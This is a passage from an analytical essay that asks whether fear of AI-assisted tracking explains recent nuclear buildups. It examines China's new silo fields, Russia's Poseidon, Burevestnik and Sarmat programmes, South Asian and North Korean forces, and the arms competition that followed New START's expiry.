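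AI can't recover a radar echo that never reached the satellite, but more satellites would help where buildings and hills block the view. By Li's geometry, a satellite that can see the road only from above 51 degrees covers about a thirteenth as much ground, so constant coverage would take nearly 300 satellites instead of 21. A constellation that large was unrealistic in 2007, but cheap radar satellites have made it much more realistic.

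Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, has studied how much of China's arsenal would survive a first strike. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu modelled an exchange with the Soviet Union in 1984 and with the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" and concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. Wu's earlier *Certainty of Uncertainty* called this standard "first strike uncertainty", meaning that the attacker can't be confident of destroying all of China's weapons. China has also put political control of its weapons ahead of their survivability, according to *Merits of Uncertainty*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar Wu gave at Harvard.

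Wu's results weaken vulnerability as an explanation for the silos. If for decades China had a force that might not survive an attack, something else must have changed around 2015. Perhaps the threat grew, or China's leaders became less willing to accept the risk.

Some Chinese experts thought the problem was already solved. In late 2020 Wang Xiangsui, a retired senior colonel, told a closed meeting that 20 years of work had guaranteed China's security even in the worst case. Liu, reporting the speech in the South China Morning Post, mentions a vast network of tunnels for moving and protecting missiles. By then crews had been digging at the silo fields for months.

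### Which American weapons worry them

Chinese experts have several fears about American technology, most of which predate the current interest in AI. Zhao notes that observers long considered missile defence the chief concern of Chinese nuclear planners. Interceptors are most dangerous to a small force, because they have to stop only the few missiles that survive a first strike.

Another fear is that the United States could destroy Chinese launchers with precise conventional weapons alone. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) reports that recent Chinese authors count precision weapons and missile defence among the non-nuclear tools that could undermine a nuclear deterrent. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, found the same belief spreading among Chinese strategists, along with a growing fear that the United States would use low-yield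 nuclear weapons in a regional war. They found limited evidence that China had changed its nuclear strategy. They also described responses that require no additional warheads, such as anti-satellite, cyber and electronic weapons against American missile defences.

China's fear of American surveillance goes back at least to the programmes that Li studied. In 1998 the United States began work on satellites to track moving vehicles, and its 2002 Nuclear Posture Review proposed a capability to attack mobile missiles. Zhao lists better American surveillance, especially from space, among the developments that could make Chinese weapons more vulnerable. He does not list AI, and Kristensen and colleagues do not include it among the likely motives for the silos. Planners who fear better surveillance may assume that AI is part of it without mentioning it. Still, China's fear of surveillance is much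 better documented than any fear of AI.

China's ballistic missile submarines are vulnerable even to detection methods that don't use AI. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Type 094 as two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian boats. In a crisis, US and allied forces would probably confine these submarines to protected waters near China, from which even their newest missile can't reach most of the United States. Zhao argued in 2018 that a survivable submarine fleet would give China less reason to expand its arsenal, but that the weaknesses of the current boats would limit this benefit. By that reasoning, noisy submarines give China a reason to build more land-based missiles, and better sonar software would strengthen that reason.

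### Whether the experts speak for the leadership

Chinese strategists' statements probably don't explain why China built the silo fields. Zhao writes that senior Chinese specialists, including some in the military, were still describing the deterrent as largely credible shortly before outsiders found the fields. Many learned of the construction from foreign researchers, and some security experts outside the nuclear field dismissed it as Western disinformation. In private, many still say they don't understand the military reason for it. Zhao attributes this to tighter secrecy and to Xi's demand for absolute loyalty, which makes it risky to voice doubts. In the limited debate over the silos, the military wanted more of them and prevailed over senior civilian experts who had doubts.

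So Li's and Wu's work is good evidence of which dangers informed Chinese specialists recognised, but it is only weak evidence of why Xi approved hundreds of silos. Official statements don't help much either. State media dismissed the silos as windmills, and a November 2025 white paper quoted by Zhang maintains that China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security".

Zhao treats this reticence as evidence that American weapons were not the main cause of the buildup. If they were, he reasons, Beijing had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. But the silence is also consistent with fear of a disarming strike, because a government with that fear might not want to advertise its weakness and might prefer an attacker to stay unsure what was in the silos.

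### Rival explanations

Kakihara (2026), in a paper for a Harvard programme on US-Japan relations, sorts the explanations into four schools. One emphasises assured retaliation, another a nuclear shield for regional war, a third politics and great-power status, and the last a security dilemma in which each side reacts to the other. Bureaucratic momentum is another possible explanation.

Zhang makes the fullest case for survivability. Zhang argues that China has always sized its force against its main adversary, and that it stopped building in the 1980s once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as the main adversary, and the old force could do little against an opponent with accurate weapons and missile defences. If Zhang is right, Chinese forces will grow as American ones improve.

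Zhao objects that China did not significantly expand its nuclear arsenal after President Reagan launched a missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. American capabilities have improved gradually since then, but China's expansion has been sudden. Zhang can explain why China did not build up after 1983, when the United States was almost an ally, but the long delay after 2002 is harder to explain.

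If missile defence were the main worry, China would probably invest in decoys, manoeuvring warheads and unusual flight paths. It has done some of this, for example by testing a weapon in 2021 that flew about 40,000 km around the world before releasing a glider. Extra missiles can also overwhelm interceptors, but Zhao doubts that silos are the most cost-effective way to do this. Perry World House dates the announcement of President Trump's "Golden Dome" missile shield to January 2025, so the shield can't have prompted the silos, but it could affect how many more missiles China builds.

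Others see the buildup as cover for a war over Taiwan. General Anthony Cotton, commander of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that Xi's directive to be ready to seize the island by 2027 was driving the buildup, according to EurAsian Times. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* offers a more defensive version, in which China wants to avoid being coerced by American nuclear superiority during a crisis over Taiwan. Under both versions, China would build more regional weapons as well as ICBMs. Kristensen and colleagues report that the number of launchers for the DF-26, which can reach Guam, rose from 18 in 2018 to about 300, though most of them probably have conventional missions. ICBMs in silos would also make Washington more cautious, but that would be true under the survivability theory too.

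Zhao's own explanation is political. Xi has called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's great-power status, and Zhao thinks Xi wants an arsenal impressive enough to persuade Washington to accept China's rise. That would favour weapons China could build quickly, and silos take less time than submarines or bombers. The denials seem to contradict this theory, but Zhao replies that Beijing expected American intelligence to find the silos anyway. He may be right, but the theory is then hard to test, because both boasting and denial would support it.

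Momentum inside the armed forces would lead China to build more than it has any clear military need for. Zhao describes officials who try to prove their loyalty by going beyond Xi's vague instructions, and links corruption, and perhaps haste, to reports of silo lids that wouldn't open. Yet the work continued after Xi removed the missile force's two top officers in 2023, so the programme didn't depend on their patronage.

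### Why build something so easy to see?

The new silo fields make more sense as a way to present an attacker with too many targets than as a way to hide missiles. Li had warned that China's fixed missiles were losing their deterrent value because American intelligence was getting better at counting them, so a government still trying to hide all its missiles would be unlikely to build more silos.

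The silos are about 3 km apart, which would force an attacker to aim at each one separately. Attacking all 320 with two warheads each would take 640 warheads, or 41% of the old New START limit. If each warhead had the 75 to 80% chance of success that Lieber and Press estimated, 13 to 20 silos would survive. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, similarly describe American ICBMs as individually vulnerable but numerous enough to survive as a force. Adding China's 48 planned DF-5 silos and 100 mobile launchers, at Li's rates, would raise the total to between about 900 and 2,300 warheads.

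The attacker has to pay the same price for an empty silo unless it can tell which ones are loaded.

| Missiles in the 320 silos | Warheads needed if the attacker can't tell which are loaded | Warheads needed if it can | Missiles expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 640 | 200 | 4 to 6 |
| 200 | 640 | 400 | 8 to 13 |
| 320 | 640 | 640 | 13 to 20 |

With 100 missiles loaded, surveillance good enough to detect every missile delivery would let an attacker use 440 fewer warheads. AI that sorted satellite images could help detect those deliveries. But there is no sign that China planned to hide its missiles among empty silos. The Pentagon counted 550 Chinese ICBM launchers and only 400 missiles, so many silos may be empty because their missiles haven't been built yet.

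The choice of missile also suits a force meant to absorb a strike. Kristensen and colleagues assume that each DF-31-class missile carries one warhead, so an attacker would use two warheads to destroy one. If the silos held DF-41s with three warheads each, those two warheads would destroy three. The fields are also beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, which is consistent with Chinese fears of a non-nuclear strike.

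Launch on warning would make the silos' visibility matter even less. The Pentagon credits China with five early-warning satellites as of early 2025, and Erickson (2025) points to Russian help and to two ICBM tests from training silos in 2023. In a 2021 exercise, a missile battalion was told that an enemy strike was five minutes away, and it launched on the spot instead of evacuating. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the battalion may not have been nuclear, and that China could want fast-firing missiles for a crisis without adopting launch on warning as a policy. They also think China stores nearly all its warheads away from the launchers. If so, it couldn't launch on warning of a surprise attack in peacetime.

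None of this suggests that AI was a main cause of the silos. China probably decided to build them too early for that, and the best-supported explanations are a general fear of an American first strike and Xi's political ambitions. Fear of better surveillance may well have contributed, since silos don't depend on staying hidden and are therefore a sensible hedge against a breakthrough in tracking. But China has also doubled the number of launchers in its DF-31A brigades, fielded a newer version that copes better off-road, and started building a new class of SSBN, the Type 096. It would hardly spend so much on mobile missiles and submarines if it were convinced that they could no longer hide. AI could have more influence on decisions that China may not yet have made, such as how many of the silos to fill and whether to keep warheads on the missiles in peacetime.

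## What Russia, India, Pakistan and other nuclear states say and build

Beijing has barely explained its silos, but Vladimir Putin has explained Russia's new weapons many times since 2018, citing American missile defence rather than AI as the threat. These weapons include Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

### Poseidon and Burevestnik

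Russian television revealed the Poseidon underwater drone, then called Status-6, in November 2015, when it broadcast a lingering shot of a briefing slide prepared for Putin. According to Geist and Lohn, most Western observers thought the leak was deliberate. The drone looks like an enormous torpedo and carries a thermonuclear warhead. A submarine would release it in the Arctic, and it would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 km/h, evade anti-submarine defences by itself and explode off the American coast. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives it a range of 10,000 km and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres.

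At 100 km/h Poseidon would need just over four days to cover its full range, so it would be useless in a disarming strike and makes sense only for retaliation. It would be loud at that speed, but hearing it wouldn't be enough to stop it. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military analyst quoted by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), says that only a few types of torpedo could catch it, and then only with great luck. He adds that the drone could wait in the ocean until it received a signal to attack.

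Burevestnik is meant to get past American defences through the air. Its reactor would let it fly close to the ground for days, so it could go around air defences and attack from an unexpected direction, as OPB's *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026) explains. American interceptors in Alaska and California couldn't stop it because they are designed to hit warheads in space.

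The ideas for a giant nuclear torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile both predate modern AI. In the 1950s, Soviet designers considered a giant thermonuclear torpedo as an alternative to missiles for delivering heavy warheads. In the early 1960s, a Soviet bomber flew with a working reactor that didn't power its engines. The United States ground-tested a nuclear engine for a cruise missile before cancelling the project in 1964. Ballistic missiles could deliver warheads faster and release less radiation.

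On the public evidence, neither weapon had entered service by late 2026. Putin announced a successful Burevestnik test in October 2023, when many Western experts doubted the weapon, according to Associated Press' *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023). Two years later Russia's top general reported a 14,000 km flight lasting about 15 hours. In August 2026 both of Russia's flight-tracking aircraft arrived at the Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya, a sign that another test might be coming, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

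Poseidon has also moved slowly. Putin said in October 2025 that a submarine had launched a Poseidon drone and that the drone's reactor had started for the first time. *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine built to carry Poseidon in regular service, was due to join the fleet in 2020 but first put to sea on 17 August 2026. It can reportedly carry six of the drones. Sputnik's Chinese service (2026) reported that in July 2026 Putin still described completing the project as a goal. The Russian analysts quoted by ifeng expect the first patrols by 2030.

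### Putin's reasons

Putin presented the new weapons in his annual address on 1 March 2018. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only one region each against ballistic missiles. In a passage reproduced in US-Russia Accord's *Excerpt widely reported section of Vladimir Putin's speech on Russian defense*, Putin recalled that Russia chose Moscow and the United States chose the missile fields around Grand Forks. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and began to deploy a wider defence. TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons* quotes Putin asking, "What have we done apart from protests and warnings?" He answered that Russia had been working on new weapons ever since.

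American interceptors can't stop a full Russian attack, but Russian planners fear that Washington might strike first and rely on interceptors to stop any surviving missiles that Russia launched in response. The United States has 44 interceptors that can engage ICBMs. If it fired four at each incoming warhead and every group of four destroyed its target, it would stop 11 warheads. That is about 1% of an attack with 1,000 warheads, but 22% of a retaliation with 50.

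Fear of missile defence and fear of detection are hard to separate, because the better an attacker is at finding Russian launchers, the fewer warheads its interceptors have to stop. A Russian planner worried about AI-assisted tracking could therefore agree with everything Putin said. But Putin named the interceptors as the threat, and both weapons are designed to go around them.

Burevestnik does little to solve the problem of detection. In the 2024 podcast *Busting the Burevestnik*, Lewis and Eveleth discuss the missile's probable deployment site, which Eveleth found in commercial satellite images. It is about 300 miles north of Moscow, next to a large nuclear storage facility. If Russia's main fear were that an enemy would find its launchers, it would be unlikely to put a new missile at a fixed site that a civilian analyst could identify before the missile was in service.

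Poseidon is a better hedge against a breakthrough in tracking mobile missiles, because it doesn't rely on them. But until the drone is released, it is only as safe as the submarine carrying it. Russia has two submarines able to carry it, *Belgorod* and *Khabarovsk*. A second *Khabarovsk*-class submarine is under construction, and a third is planned. An enemy would have far fewer of these submarines to trail than there were Soviet SSBNs in the Cold War.

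### RAND's reading, and the return to silos

Geist and Lohn interpret Poseidon as a response to both American counterforce and missile defence. They also give AI two roles, as a component of the weapon and as a reason for building it, and only the second supports the claim that AI drives buildups. The drone would have to navigate and avoid defences by itself because radio signals barely penetrate seawater, and they say recent progress in AI had made this possible. AI would be a reason for building Poseidon only if Russia had ordered it because American AI was threatening its older forces.

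The evidence for that second role is thinner. Geist and Lohn write that Russia and China both appear to believe that the United States is trying to use AI against their nuclear forces, and they point to a heated debate in the Russian military press about Russia's vulnerabilities. This shows that the fear existed among Russian analysts. But work on *Khabarovsk* began in July 2014, so Poseidon was probably well under way before most of the current excitement about AI. There is also no public information on how much modern AI the drone needs, and simpler software might be enough to follow a planned route across a deep ocean.

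Geist and Lohn's account of the Sarmat, a large silo-based ICBM that can carry up to 16 warheads, comes closest to directly linking a new Russian weapon to fear of tracking. Around 2000, Moscow expected to scrap its big silo missiles and rely on mobile ones. Geist and Lohn think anxiety about American threats to the mobile missiles helped reverse this plan. Silos are easy to find, so the Sarmat would depend on being launched during an attack, or on Mozyr, a defensive system that would try to make incoming warheads explode before they reached the silo.

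American missile defence and the age of Russia's heavy missiles are a simpler explanation for much of this. The START II treaty, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II in June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect. A missile with many warheads and room for decoys is an obvious way to overwhelm interceptors. Russia has not given up on hiding its missiles, either. It has kept buying the Yars, an ICBM that it deploys mostly on mobile launchers, and the defence ministry reported more of them entering service in 2025.

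The Sarmat is also a poor answer to a disarming strike unless Russia launches it before the incoming warheads arrive. At Lieber and Press's odds, a Sarmat still in its silo would have only a 4 to 6% chance of surviving two American warheads, and the attacker would have used those two to destroy 16 Russian ones. Launch on warning can be an alternative to a buildup, but a buildup of missiles like the Sarmat depends on it.

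Russia successfully tested its Sarmat missile on 12 May 2026, after a successful test in 2022 and several failures. Liang (2026), in *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, reports that Moscow planned to put the first regiment on duty by the end of the year. Satellite images from June show a loading vehicle and a crane beside a silo at Uzhur in Siberia. Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, concluded that crews may have installed a missile there.

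### Bargaining, prestige and the weapons industry

"Nobody wanted to talk to us," Putin said in the 2018 speech. "Now listen to us." The line, quoted in WHYY's *Putin says Russia has new nuclear weapons that can't be intercepted* (2018), suggests he wanted the weapons partly to bargain with. Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* notes that New START would have limited the Sarmat but not Poseidon or Burevestnik. Washington would have had to offer something in return for limits on those two.

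Putin was also speaking to a domestic audience, 17 days before an election. He played videos on giant screens of the weapons flying towards their targets. Coalson and Schreck (2018) noted in *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* that he opened by greeting the "Citizens of Russia", whereas a year earlier he had first greeted his colleagues in parliament. One expert quoted by the Barents Observer considers Poseidon primarily a psychological weapon.

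Russia's spending priorities offer some support for the prestige theory. According to an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear forces fell from 95% to 92% during 2025, but Putin seemed unconcerned. He was more interested in Poseidon, Burevestnik and the Oreshnik, a missile with a range of up to 5,000 km. A leader worried mainly about surviving an American strike would presumably care more about the missiles and submarines that make up nearly all of the deterrent. But the three-point fall is small, and sanctions or the war in Ukraine could explain it.

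Weapons designers may have had their own reasons for keeping the projects alive. Lewis and Eveleth raise bureaucratic politics as a possible driver of Burevestnik, which would help explain why such an awkward weapon has survived years of trouble. The Sarmat's history at least shows a defence industry under pressure to appear successful. *Sarmat Missile Held Back By Repeated Delays Despite Kremlin Boasts* (Hancock, 2026) describes leaked internal documents that show manufacturers and agencies cutting corners. Putin had said the missile would be ready by the end of 2022, and officials declared it ready in September 2023, but in October 2025 Putin admitted that Russia still hadn't deployed it.

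If official statements are that unreliable about whether a missile is in service, they can't settle why Russia wanted it. They show which reason a government wants others to believe, and a reason repeated for eight years is stronger evidence of motive than one given in a single speech. Procurement records are better evidence of timing, cost and priority, and they can rule out some motives. For example, a submarine begun in 2014 can't be a response to a sensor developed in 2020. But an order for the same missile could come from a general who fears a first strike, a president who wants attention or a manufacturer that needs work. Minutes of the decision would be much more informative, but no nuclear power publishes them while they are still relevant.

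### India and Pakistan

In South Asia the fear of losing a second-strike force is more explicit. In the online security magazine South Asian Voices, a review of Lieber and Press's article applies their argument to India and Pakistan. It lists India's more accurate missiles, multiple warheads, missile defences, radar satellites and anti-submarine forces, and concludes that India may be drifting towards counterforce. That would undermine India's official 2003 promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan makes no such promise, but the review argues that it lacks the satellites and missiles to disarm a country as large as India, so its main problem is keeping its own arsenal safe.

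The review describes India's purchases better than it assesses what they could achieve. A radar satellite that can image a missile base may still be unable to track the launchers once they leave it. According to the review, it is doubtful that any country could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, and the enemy could retaliate with those that survived. The review does not mention AI. Better software would make India's satellites more useful, but Pakistan is worried even without it.

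India also has to consider China. Its Agni-V missile can fly more than 5,000 km, much farther than India needs to reach any target in Pakistan, and in March 2024 India tested it with multiple warheads. Those warheads would help India retaliate against China, which is building more missiles and better missile defences. But Pakistan can't assume that India would use the warheads, or its satellites, only against China, so India's efforts to protect itself from China could also frighten Pakistan.

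Pakistan's armed forces have given survivability and missile defence as reasons for new weapons. In January 2017 they tested the Ababeel, a ballistic missile designed to carry several warheads, and said it was meant to get past the region's growing missile defences. That month they also tested the Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile, and described it as a second-strike capability. On 30 April 2026 Pakistan commissioned the first of eight Hangor-class submarines, which many analysts expect to carry the Babur-3. The submarines are conventionally powered, so they must come near the surface more often than an SSBN.

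SIPRI estimates that India's arsenal grew from 150 warheads in January 2020 to 180 in January 2025, while Pakistan's grew from 160 to 170. Pakistan would probably have added more if it feared an Indian disarming strike as much as its writers suggest. But it may have been short of money or nuclear material, or trusted its mobile launchers to stay hidden.

The fighting of May 2025 gave Pakistan a new reason to worry about conventional weapons. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan, and both countries used missiles and drones over four days. India hit several air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Indian air force also denied rumours that it had bombed a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. Johnson's account of inadvertent escalation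 describes this sort of confusion between conventional and nuclear targets.

But air bases don't move, so the strikes tested India's missiles but not its ability to find hidden launchers. Pakistan's most visible response was also conventional, a new army rocket force announced in August 2025 to give it more ways to hit back without nuclear weapons. More accurate Indian missiles contributed to a conventional arms buildup, but not to a nuclear one.

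### North Korea

North Korea, the subject of Lieber and Press's road model, comes closest to behaving as the theory predicts. It has fired missiles from a train and from beneath a reservoir, and in 2023 it began testing a solid-fuel ICBM, which takes less time to prepare for launch than a liquid-fuelled one. A law passed in September 2022 requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. North Korea would have reason to do all this even without AI, because its roads are few, its enemies are close and its arsenal is small.

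### When one buildup leads to another

New START expired in February 2026, which removed the last limits on the American and Russian arsenals. Arab News' *Russia tests long-range missile after US nuclear treaty expires* reports that Russia tested the Sarmat missile that May. The treaty's end allowed Russia to deploy more warheads, but it did not cause Russia to design the Sarmat, which had already been in development for many years.

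The argument for a larger force was already well developed in the United States. A bipartisan commission created by Congress recommended in October 2023 that the country prepare to load more warheads onto its existing missiles, partly because China's buildup was increasing the number of targets for American weapons. American planners target an enemy's nuclear forces, so new silos almost automatically create demand for more warheads. France says its planned expansion is for the security of other European states.

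Governments cite other countries' weapons more than AI when they explain their buildups. American planners point to China and Russia, Pakistan to India, and Putin to interceptors, while India focuses on China. A rival's missiles are also a much more convenient reason to give, because a government can use photographs of silos to persuade a legislature without revealing weaknesses in its own forces. Public explanations therefore probably understate governments' fear that their forces could be detected, though nobody can say by how much.

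One buildup does not automatically produce the next, as Pakistan's slow growth shows. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer would have constrained Russia little, since the limits did not cover Poseidon and Burevestnik, and it suggests that Moscow cared more about having some warheads that could get through missile defences than about having more warheads. With the offer, Putin warned about American plans for missile defence, including interceptors in space. If the United States builds those, Russia will have a reason to field more of its new weapons whatever happens in AI, and better tracking would strengthen that reason.
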